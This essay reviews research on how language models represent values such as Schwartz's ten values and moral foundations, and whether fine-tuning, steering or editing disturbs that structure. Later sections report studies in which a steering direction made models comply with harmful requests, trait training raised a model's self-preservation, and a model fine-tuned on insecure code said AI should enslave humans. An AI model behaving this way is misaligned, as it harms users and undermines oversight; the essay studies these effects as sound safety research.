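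Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think models need more than a place in a linguistic community. They separate five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it is about. As Grindrod explains their account, the representation must carry information that traces back causally to the thing, and the system must have acquired a function that involves the world. For example, a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake only because evolution gave it the function of catching flies.

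Text supplies the causal connection, but predicting the next word looks like a function that concerns only words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire the function of matching the world through training on human feedback, when people reward it for true answers. They also allow for other routes, such as learning the rules of a game from many records of play. They say that none of this amounts to understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what value reference has for a model if it isn't evidence of understanding.

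If they are right, fine-tuning threatens the anchor of a value word but may also provide it. The kind of fine-tuning would then matter a good deal. People who rate answers for honesty give the model a function that concerns honesty, whereas an automatic check on a sum does not.

Grindrod doubts that a comparatively small stage of training could make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, since GPT-3 was already impressive before any such training. Søgaard objects more sharply that if a model were so good that feedback changed none of its weights, it would be identical before and after training, yet on this view it would refer only afterward. He also imagines two companies that fine-tune copies of one model, the first to make it non-sexist and the second to make it socialist, and happen to arrive at the same weights. He doubts that the same output would mean different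 things coming from the two models.

These cases are odd, but I don't think they are absurd. A perfect forgery of a banknote is identical to a real one but is still a forgery because of where it came from. If a word's history fixes its reference, a drift study has a practical problem, because no measurement of the model's activations can confirm that the reference is intact.

However, measurements can include the cases to which a model applies a word, and a 2026 forum post gives a reason to check them. Its writer, a regular user of Anthropic's Claude models, complains that AI companies use value words to justify constraints that have other motives. For instance, a model may refuse to reproduce a text and cite respect for creators, though the writer thinks the decisive reason is the risk of a lawsuit. If such explanations are common in training, the writer argues, the model may learn a different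 meaning for "respect", or learn to justify any decision with a value word. The post offers impressions, not measurements, so it isn't evidence that this has happened. But the change it describes could leave "respect" as close as ever to "dignity" and "courtesy", so to detect it, a researcher would have to give the model cases in which the real motive is known and see which ones it attributes to respect.

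## Do language models arrange values as people do, and does instruction tuning keep the arrangement?

To judge how a model relates its value concepts, researchers need a reference outside the model, and one candidate is how people's own values relate to each other. Psychologists have surveyed people's values for decades and found which ones tend to go together. If a model's concepts of care, power and tradition are related in similar ways, it has probably learned something close to the human concepts. Researchers can then check whether the similarity persists after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests.

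### Ten values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere share ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for the people close to us, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Schwartz placed the values on a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Giving up a promotion to nurse a friend, for example, serves benevolence at the expense of achievement, so the two lie across from each other. Keeping up a family custom often pleases relatives as well, so tradition lies close to conformity. The circle has four broad regions, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. A later version divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones.

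The evidence comes from questionnaires such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people read 40 short descriptions of fictional characters and rate on a six-point scale how much each one resembles them. Researchers correlate the scores for every pair of values and map the values so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. The values usually form a rough circle. Schwartz's original tests covered 20 countries, and *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) cites later work in 49 cultural groups. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes the cross-cultural support as broad.

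However, these surveys measure what people care about. People who prize power tend not to prize universalism, but that doesn't mean the two concepts are far apart. A historian of revolutions, for example, may often discuss them together. A model could therefore understand each value and still not arrange them in Schwartz's circle. A match with the circle is good evidence that the model has learned how human values relate, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

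### Moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people judge whether acts are moral by several partly separate standards: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its proponents later added liberty. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" standards, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" standards, which hold communities together.

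*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that people's moral concerns are distinct only to a degree. Surveys often find several dimensions, but these correlate. Brain imaging shows overlapping activity for different moral concerns, though finer analysis can still distinguish the patterns. According to a rival theory, all moral judgement reduces to perceived harm.

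The theory predicts much less about geometry than Schwartz's does, because it specifies two groups and no angles. The groups also depend on the version of the theory. A 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality (roughly, people getting what they deserve), and studies that use the revision may put proportionality in the binding group.

### Twenty value vectors

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether value directions inside language models form Schwartz's circle. They used Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus objectivity, and built 26,428 items. Each item has a question, a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that doesn't.

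Nearly all the items come from 9,324 arguments that annotators had already labelled with values. For example, an argument might conclude that a town should close a street to cars, because children could then play there safely. The conclusion becomes the question, and the reason becomes the answer that expresses personal security. A language model then writes the neutral answer, for instance by disputing the cost. The team checked 100 of these generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. Most of the other 11 either expressed the value or differed too little from the original answer.

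For each value, the researchers sampled 200 items and kept a tenth of them for testing. They then built a vector with each of seven steering methods. The simplest, contrastive activation addition, is the usual subtraction of average activations. A sparse method does the subtraction after passing the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features from a long learned list. To compare methods that work in different ways, the team defined each value's vector v as the average change that steering makes to the activations. They subtracted the mean of all 20 vectors and scaled the results to length 1:

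u_b = (v_b − v̄) / |v_b − v̄|

The subtraction removes whatever the 20 vectors share, such as the general difference between appealing to a value and not appealing to one. The cosines between the u vectors give the model's similarity for each of the 190 pairs of values. The theory's similarities for the same pairs come from the evenly spaced circle of 20 values described earlier. Abootorabi and colleagues correlated the ranks of the two lists, so a score of 1 means that the pairs have the same order, from most to least similar, in the model and on the circle.

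The table shows the results for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how much more often the base model picked the answer expressing a value when steered towards that value, as an average in percentage points.

| Method | Match with circle, base | Match with circle, tuned | Steering gain, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | none |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
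| Sparse method (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Rotation on a sphere (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Path through activation space (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| Vector trained on answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Vector trained on preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |

Every score is lower in the tuned model. Among base models of the same family, the score for contrastive addition rose steadily from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at nine billion. The tuned nine-billion model scored 0.24, so it matches the circle about as well as the 0.8-billion base model. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift".

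### Steering without the circle

The last three methods in the table produce almost no circle, yet two of them steer the base model nearly as well as the sparse method does. Abootorabi and colleagues' explanation is that these methods don't use the model's own representation of a value. They adjust a vector until the model is more likely to give the desired answer, and any direction that has this effect will do. Their success at steering is therefore little evidence of how the model represents values.

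The methods differed more on Llama-3.1-8B. The same three raised the choice of value-expressing answers by only 6 to 7.5 points, while contrastive addition, the sparse method and the spherical method raised it by 17.6 to 19.9. The claim that steering doesn't need geometry therefore rests mainly on the Qwen results.

The researchers also steered the model towards each value and tested it on questions about the other 19, correcting for vectors that were strong overall and values that were easy to promote. With the methods that compare activations, the corrected effect tended to be positive for neighbouring values and negative for opposing ones, as it might be in a person whose priorities had changed. With the three behaviour-trained methods, there was little such pattern on Qwen, and on Llama it tended to reverse, with opposing values gaining more than neighbouring ones.

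Across the 14 combinations of method and model, how closely a vector set matched the circle correlated at 0.84 with how human-like its transfer was. Steering gain correlated with human-like transfer at 0.78, and 14 cases are too few to show that the match with the circle is the better predictor. Each value also had only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moved a score by about five points. The difference between the two groups of methods is more convincing than the ranking of the two predictors.

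A score depends on both the model and the method used to extract the vectors, which matters for measuring value drift. The same base model scores 0.51 with one method and 0.03 with another, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the relations.

### What the drop could mean

The fall from 0.46 to 0.24 comes from one pair of models. Several methods support it, but they were all applied to that same pair. Chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the fall, since a fresh sample changed the base model's scores by only 0.02 for contrastive addition and 0.06 for the sparse method. The kind of item matters more, as the base model's scores fell to 0.32 and 0.31 when the researchers favoured arguments with a single value label. For the sparse method, that fall is larger than the one instruction tuning produced.

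The labels may explain part of the circle. Annotators often gave an argument several values, so the collection has nearly three items for every argument. The same argument can help define both benevolence and universalism, which makes their vectors more similar. This overlap would exaggerate the circle in both versions of the model, so some of the structure comes from the annotators' labels, but the overlap doesn't account for the drop.

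The statistical significance is also overstated, because Abootorabi and colleagues treat the 190 pairs as independent observations although they come from only 20 vectors. A fairer test would shuffle the value names and count how often a random order matches as well. Yeste and Rosso used such a control with a program that labels sentences with values. The true order of the circle helped no more than a random one when they built it into the program's training, but only the true order made the labels more coherent when they used it to choose among the trained program's candidate labels.

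More seriously, a match with Schwartz's theory doesn't measure drift. To find out how far the relations moved, one would correlate the base model's 190 similarities with the tuned model's, as in representational similarity analysis, and the paper doesn't report that figure. The two published scores hardly constrain it. If r₁ and r₂ are the linear correlations of two lists with a third, the correlation between the two lists must lie within

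r₁r₂ ± √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

For contrastive addition, the linear correlations with the circle are 0.475 before tuning and 0.253 after. The correlation between the two models could therefore be anything from −0.73 to 0.97, so tuning might have left the relations nearly intact or rearranged most of them. Even a perfect correlation with the circle after tuning would not show that each value had kept its place, because swapping every value with its opposite preserves all the similarities on the circle.

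Another measure from the same experiment suggests that the broad structure survived. It is the average cosine for values in the same small family, such as the two kinds of benevolence, minus the average for values from opposing regions. For the sparse method, this difference was 0.395 in the base model and 0.393 in the tuned one, so the lower rank correlation must come largely from the finer ordering of the pairs. With contrastive addition, however, it shrank from 0.39 to 0.26.

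Tuning could produce a real change in the measured similarities without changing the concepts. An assistant learns which answers to give as well as what they mean, so its activations while reading an answer may reflect whether it would give that answer. Take two values at right angles, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let the third coordinate represent approval, meaning whether the model would give answers that express the value. If tuning sets approval to 1 for both values, they become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. If it sets approval to 1 for one and −1 for the other, the cosine falls to −0.5. The first two coordinates stay the same in both cases, so a change in the model's value commitments would have distorted the apparent geometry of its value concepts. A researcher could test for this by finding the approval direction, removing it from all 20 vectors and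 checking whether the circle returns.

The base model already arranged values quite differently from the ideal circle, since a linear correlation of about 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in its similarities. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that human questionnaires also recover the circle only approximately. Without the same score for human data, it's hard to say how much of the gap between 0.5 and 1 is a failing of the model.

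### The circle in tuned models

Instruction-tuned models can reproduce the relations among values in their answers, which they shouldn't be able to do if tuning had destroyed those relations. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven tuned models to imagine being a person who strongly holds one of Schwartz's ten values, such as power, and then gave them the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They combined the answers into simulated populations, mapped the values as psychologists do, and fitted the map to the human one by Procrustes alignment. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the fits ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

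The prompt described only one value, so the models had to infer that someone who values power would probably score low on universalism. This inference uses the relations between values, but it doesn't show how the activations are arranged, and a model might play the part well by drawing on what psychologists have written about such people. Yehudai and colleagues didn't test base models, so their study can't show what instruction tuning changed.

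The match is less complete when researchers don't start from Schwartz's list. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors from language models. One of them, risk-taking, closely follows an axis of Schwartz's circle, correlating at 0.60 with self-direction and −0.78 with security. Another, rationality, correlates no higher than 0.47 with any of Schwartz's values.

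Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for the circle in the activations of three tuned models. They collected answers to 26,334 real user queries in two conditions. In the first, the model had no instructions about values. In the second, a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, told it to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and subtracting one group's activations from the other's gave a direction for each condition. Han and colleagues call the first direction intrinsic and the second prompted. The two overlapped but were far from identical.

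Part of the difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions had little to do with values. Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one gave similar vectors for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering along the average of these vectors made the models more likely to obey harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success on one set of such requests rose from 13 per cent to well over 90. A direction extracted by telling a model to value tradition therefore contains a good deal of obedience. Instruction tuning trains obedience, so it can also change the measured direction while the concept stays the same.

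Han and colleagues next found the axis that each value's intrinsic and prompted directions have most in common, then fitted the ten shared axes to Schwartz's circle. As controls, they also fitted random directions and the real axes with shuffled names.

| Model | Four regions: shared axes | Four regions: random | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random | Ten values: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
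| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Four points are easy to rotate and stretch into place, so even random directions reach a fit of 0.56 for the four regions, not far below the models' 0.71. With all ten values, every model fits better than shuffled names do, but only Qwen2.5-7B clearly fits better than random directions. Han and colleagues conclude that the shared axes capture structured value semantics. The evidence supports this for Qwen2.5-7B but is thin for the other two models.

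These fits are also far below the 0.71 to 0.88 that Yehudai and colleagues found when they applied a similar measure to models' answers. The models and targets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that tuned models can work out relations between values that don't show up in the distances among ten directions, so a concept's inferential role may be more intact than its geometry.

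### Moral directions before any tuning

Research on moral foundations shows more clearly what is present before instruction tuning. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six foundations in three base models from the research institute Ai2's OLMo family. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic.

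In the one-billion-parameter model, the six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, so they were distinct but pointed partly in a common direction. Reblitz-Richardson built probes the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, and found an average cosine of only 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that an arbitrary set of concepts does not.

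A third comparison shows that the choice of contrast could easily have produced this result. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single common set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. The directions looked related because they shared the same neutral sentences. Matched neutral sentences remove this effect, but moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Without a control set of charged but non-moral sentences, the shared component could be emotional intensity. Whether models represent moral goodness separately from other kinds of value is a further question.

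The structure appears early in pretraining. Ai2 has released 37 snapshots of the small model from its first 36,000 steps. The average cosine was 0.06 at the start, 0.31 after 2,000 steps and 0.34 after 5,000, and then declined slowly to 0.29. The probes were right 87 per cent of the time at step 2,000, and their accuracy later rose to about 97 per cent. The model learned a rough arrangement of the foundations from ordinary text, without any training to behave well.

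That arrangement showed no sign of the individualizing and binding groups. The most consistent pairing, in 10 of the 16 layers, was care with sanctity, which belong to different groups. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protection, of people in one case and of sacred things in the other. The test of the predicted grouping could not have reached statistical significance, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even a perfect result would have had a one in ten chance of arising at random, and the usual threshold is one in twenty. Even so, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

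Abootorabi and colleagues did find closer relations within the groups. With contrastive addition, cosines were about 0.1 higher on average within groups than between them. They used the revised theory, with two foundations in one group and four in the other. There are only 15 ways to make that split, so their result couldn't have passed the usual 0.05 threshold in a shuffling test either. Neither study gives much evidence about whether models share this part of human moral psychology.

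Reblitz-Richardson trained probes with 2,049 parameters on only 32 pairs per foundation. Resampling the pairs gave reasonably stable directions from the seventh layer onwards, but less stable ones in earlier layers. Directions from a separate set of 30 published vignettes had positive but low cosine similarities with the originals (0.07 to 0.21). The evidence for a common moral component is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact position of any one foundation.

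The same study also covered conflicts between two foundations. In one scenario, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson extracted a direction for each of the 15 possible conflicts and measured how much of it lay in the plane of the two foundations involved. The average was 12 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for planes of unrelated foundations. Differences in writing style account for some of the remainder, since the dilemmas were small stories and the original sentences were plain statements. Even so, intact relations among simple value concepts may be weak evidence of how a model represents a hard case.

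### Seven models before and after

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, so their study is a useful check on a result from a single pair. They built a direction for each of five moral foundations from about 200 short scenarios. Then they took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far along the direction they fell, compared with a baseline for mere breaches of social convention. Their score is the distance between the two distributions divided by their spread, so 0 means complete overlap.

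All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with scores from 0.16 to 0.71. The effect of instruction tuning varied by model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the score for sanctity rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five scores fell, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The losses were mostly smaller in the larger Qwen models, and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed.

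Steering followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to the models' activations and measured how much their answers to a moral questionnaire changed. The answers changed two to four times as much in the base Qwen models as in their tuned versions, while tuning increased the change in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The separation scores measure how distinctly a model represents each foundation, which can change while the angles between foundations stay the same. The researchers also measured both versions at the base model's best layer, so a concept that had become clearer at another layer would look weaker. But the results differ between model families, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning generally erodes moral structure. Abootorabi and colleagues tested a pair of Qwen models, and the loss they found may reflect how Alibaba trains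 its assistants. Repeating their comparison on the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B would be a good way to test this.

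## When one concept is changed, do its neighbours move?

Instruction tuning changes so many things at once that comparing a model before and after can't show whether a change in one concept caused a change in another. To test this, researchers have to change one thing and measure the rest. They have done this by rewriting single facts in a model's weights, by interfering with one direction while a model runs, and by fine-tuning on a narrow kind of example. The first two aren't fine-tuning, but they are easier to interpret because researchers know exactly what they changed.

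### Editing one fact on a ring

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on the positions of 2,048 invented entities in three unrelated circular orders. The orders are like separate breakfast, lunch and dinner seating plans for the same guests at a round table. Within one plan, if Bob is on Alice's left and Carol is on Bob's left, then Carol is two places from Alice, and Alice is on Bob's right. The training text covered neighbours up to four places away in both directions. The network learned to infer relations that did not appear directly in the text, and its representations of the entities formed rings.

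The researchers then used ROME, an editing method that inserts a fact by changing one of the network's weight matrices. An edit might put Carol on Alice's left instead of Bob. Carol sits one place from Bob, so this edit has a distance of 1. Choosing Dan, who sits beyond Carol, would give a distance of 2. To measure the distortion, the team compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

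R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of pairwise distances, and ‖·‖ measures a table's overall size, as before. The table below gives the average R and the average change, in percentage points, in the share of facts the network recalled correctly. The "untouched" order is one the researchers neither edited nor used to limit the edit's side effects.

| Edit distance | R, edited order | R, untouched order | Recall, edited order | Recall, untouched order |
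|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 21.9 | −67.0 | −67.0 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 26.5 | −77.1 | −76.1 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 28.7 | −77.9 | −77.9 |

The untouched order was damaged as much as the edited one. But both orders contain the same entities, so the experiment doesn't show that damage spreads to things unconnected to the edited fact.

The size of R is hard to interpret. Its formula gives a plain ratio, so a value of 28 would mean the rings had grown to about 28 times their original size. Even a value of 1.8 would require typical distances to be at least one and a half times what they were, which would be surprising after an edit that lowered the network's recall by less than two points. The values would be more plausible as percentages, but the published tables give no unit. The rise in R with edit distance is therefore more reliable than the amount of distortion. Unlike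 CKA, R also registers harmless changes of scale, so it would be 1 if every distance doubled.

R tracks damage within this experiment. Nishi and colleagues also made corrective edits, which fix facts the network had learned wrongly. Across these edits, R accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). R is less useful for comparing editing methods. Three newer methods produced R values that peaked between about 6 and 9, far below ROME's, yet edits of distance 4 still lowered recall by 46 to 70 points.

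### Why an edit spreads

The arithmetic of such an edit explains why neighbours move. ROME adds a simple matrix to the existing weights W:

W_new = W + u vᵀ

The layer's output for an input k then changes by u(v · k). The vector u sets the direction of the change, and the inner product v · k sets its size. An edit aimed at one input therefore affects every other input that isn't perpendicular to v.

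In the earlier example, honesty is at 0°, candour at 30°, tact at 80° and cruelty at 180°. If v points at honesty and honesty's output moves by u, candour's moves by 0.87u, tact's by 0.17u and cruelty's by −u. Honesty and candour move by similar amounts in the same direction, so the distance between them hardly changes, while tact moves much less and cruelty moves the opposite way. A concept's closest neighbours can therefore show a lot of absolute drift but little relational drift, and the larger relational changes may be with more distant concepts.

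Editing is a fair model of fine-tuning in that both add matrices of the form u vᵀ to a layer like this one. A single training example adds one such matrix, where v is the layer's input for that example, and fine-tuning adds up thousands of these changes.

In other respects it is a much harsher test. After an edit puts Carol on Alice's left, the remaining facts still imply that Bob sits there, and no seating plan can satisfy all of them. ROME still optimises the edit until the model outputs the new fact. Ordinary training data usually describes a possible situation, with many examples that support each other, so a model can gradually learn a new arrangement that is also consistent. Contradiction doesn't fully explain the damage, because corrective edits made the facts more consistent and still lowered recall by 22 points on average. The network's activations also had only 24 dimensions, which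 allow at most 24 mutually perpendicular vectors, so almost any edit had to disturb many entities. A large language model has thousands of dimensions and much more room to keep unrelated concepts apart.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on an artificial language, in which rules at four levels build sequences out of progressively smaller parts. The researchers replaced the rules at one level, left the other levels alone and fine-tuned for 1.25 million steps. Lower parts of the structure changed less, and only temporarily. Gradually learning a consistent change to one set of rules didn't destroy the others.

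Language models suffer some of the same damage as the small network. Nishi and colleagues inserted 36 false facts about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct, such as that the month eight months after January is August. As the false answers went from being one month off to three months off, the ring of months inside the model lost its shape, and the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually fell. They note that earlier studies detected such losses most consistently after many edits in sequence. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* proposes a theoretical explanation for the wider losses, in which local changes spread along fragile directions in the representation space.

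The effect of distance was much weaker for facts that don't form a ring. When Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, an older model, to place each of 25 European cities in a different country, choosing the country farthest away in the model's representation space caused only 15 per cent more distortion on average than choosing the nearest. These experiments make it plausible that changing one concept disturbs others, but none of them involved editing a value, and values may be much less tightly constrained than seating plans, where one fact determines many others.

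### Moral value in judgements of grammar and price

Some language models, unlike people, have trouble recognising that a sentence about an immoral act, such as abandoning one's children, can be perfectly grammatical. For *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very good, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. A second set varied the price of a background object instead, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch. In human ratings, morality was almost unrelated to grammar, with a correlation of 0.05, and to price.

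Models rated the same sentences from −10 to 10. For grammar, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to the grammatical sentence about abandoned children and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to pay for clean water. The table shows how strongly several models' grammar and price ratings followed the human ratings of morality.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
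|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The two closed models in the table and some open ones show no effect on grammar, but both closed models still show the effect on price. Cho and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and found overlapping directions in both versions, so instruction tuning didn't create the overlap. They suspect that pretraining contributes, since people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases.

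Morality influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings barely responded to either and agreed closely with people's, at 0.91 or above. Two concepts may therefore be neighbours in the geometry even though only one of them affects how the model applies the other.

To test whether moral information was causing the errors, the researchers changed the models' activations while they rated the sentences. Ordinary ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along a direction. Cho and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, so they subtracted it twice:

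x_new = x − 2(x · m)m

Here m is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. If m is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 2), ordinary ablation gives (0, 2). Double ablation gives (−3, 2), which reverses the moral part instead of erasing it.

Doing this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B made the model's price ratings more accurate, raising their correlation with real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings also improved and its moral ratings got worse, but its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change. The results for two other models were similar.

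A complete reversal should have produced the opposite bias, making wicked sentences seem more grammatical than kind ones. The improvement suggests the reversal was only partial. The model probably carries moral information in several places, and flipping it in one layer may have cancelled what remained elsewhere.

This experiment is further from fine-tuning than a knowledge edit is, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The grammar and price directions didn't move either, but the model used them differently because its judgements of grammar and price had been drawing on its representation of right and wrong. The same dependence could spread the effects of moral training to judgements that nobody meant to train, unless the later layers adjusted during training.

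The result also gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning should preserve every relation. Describing something cruel does not make a sentence ungrammatical. A model that lost the connection between cruelty and ungrammaticality during fine-tuning would show relational drift, but it would understand grammar better.

### Training on one trait at a time

Fine-tuning can spread a new association to contexts unrelated to the training text. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models on unusual passages and checked whether key words from those passages appeared where they didn't belong. For instance, a model trained on a passage about a town where bananas are purple might start calling other things purple. The effect was stronger when the model had assigned the key word a low probability before training. This resembles the greater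 damage caused by more distant edits. But a model can use the word "purple" too often without any change in its concept of purple.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, come closest to testing whether neighbouring values move. They chose 24 traits, including honesty combined with humility, cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They trained copies of three models on one trait at a time and then scored each copy on all 24. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned from 50 answers that expressed the trait. In reinforcement learning, another language model judged how strongly each answer expressed it, and that score was the reward. The effect of training trait A on trait B is

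S(A → B) = z_B(after training on A) − z_B(before training)

where z_B is the judge's score for trait B, converted to log odds and divided by its standard deviation.

Other traits also moved, on average about a quarter as much as the trained one across all the successful runs, including some that used only prompts. Some of the changes were unwelcome. Supervised training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests (by 0.84 on average) and more punitive (by 0.62). This may be because the models learned to go along with people rather than work with them, though the researchers didn't test this. Training a model to claim that it was sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10.

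It is less clear that these traits moved because they were neighbours. Hunter and colleagues drew one measure of nearness from research on human personality, which indicates, for example, that honest and humble people tend not to be narcissistic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 turned these findings into a forecast for every pair of traits, and the forecast correlated at 0.32 with the effects of supervised fine-tuning. A cruder forecast correlated more strongly, at 0.58. It ignored which trait the researchers had trained and predicted that each trait would shift by its average shift in the other runs.

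Training on answers that expressed no particular trait also changed the models' scores, so much of the movement seems to come from fine-tuning itself. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average shifts were strongly towards the base version, as if almost any new training undid part of the instruction tuning. A researcher who trained a model on candour and found that its honesty had changed would have to rule out this general drift before concluding that the two concepts were connected.

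The effects were also lopsided, as they were for grammar and morality. In the two models where supervised training on honesty and humility worked, it lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged (−0.08). The effect of training one trait on another predicted the reverse effect poorly in supervised fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.18) and better in reinforcement learning (0.56). The two methods also often moved different traits when they targeted the same one. Fixed distances between concepts can't by themselves predict results that depend on which concept is trained and by which method.

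In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues ran 50 neutral prompts through each of 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how each copy's average activation had shifted from the base model's. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly in the same direction, with cosines from 0.09 to 0.84, and a component common to all the copies made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed this component, the shifts for traits with opposite effects on behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs.

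That measurement shows where fine-tuning pushed the model's activations on neutral text. It doesn't show where the model placed honesty afterwards, because the researchers didn't extract a direction for honesty from labelled examples in each copy. No published study seems to have trained a model on a neighbour of a value concept and then measured that concept directly. Such a study could run stories about honest and deceptive strangers through the copy trained on cooperation, extract the honesty direction, and compare its angles with other concepts' directions to the same angles in a copy trained on nothing in particular. The stories should be about other people, because questions about the model's own conduct would test its commitment to honesty along with its concept of it.

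### Insecure code and hostile answers

Emergent misalignment is the most dramatic case of training that spreads. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class.

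Other researchers have looked for the change inside the models. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used subtraction to find the direction that separates a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Removing that direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced similar directions back to attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model.

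In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after this kind of training. They reported several features that correspond to misaligned characters. They could use the most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, to predict whether a model would be misaligned. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

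Good behaviour before fine-tuning gives little protection against misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models that had seen different mixtures of text about AI during pretraining. One had seen extra material about well-behaved AI systems and was much less misaligned to begin with. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice.

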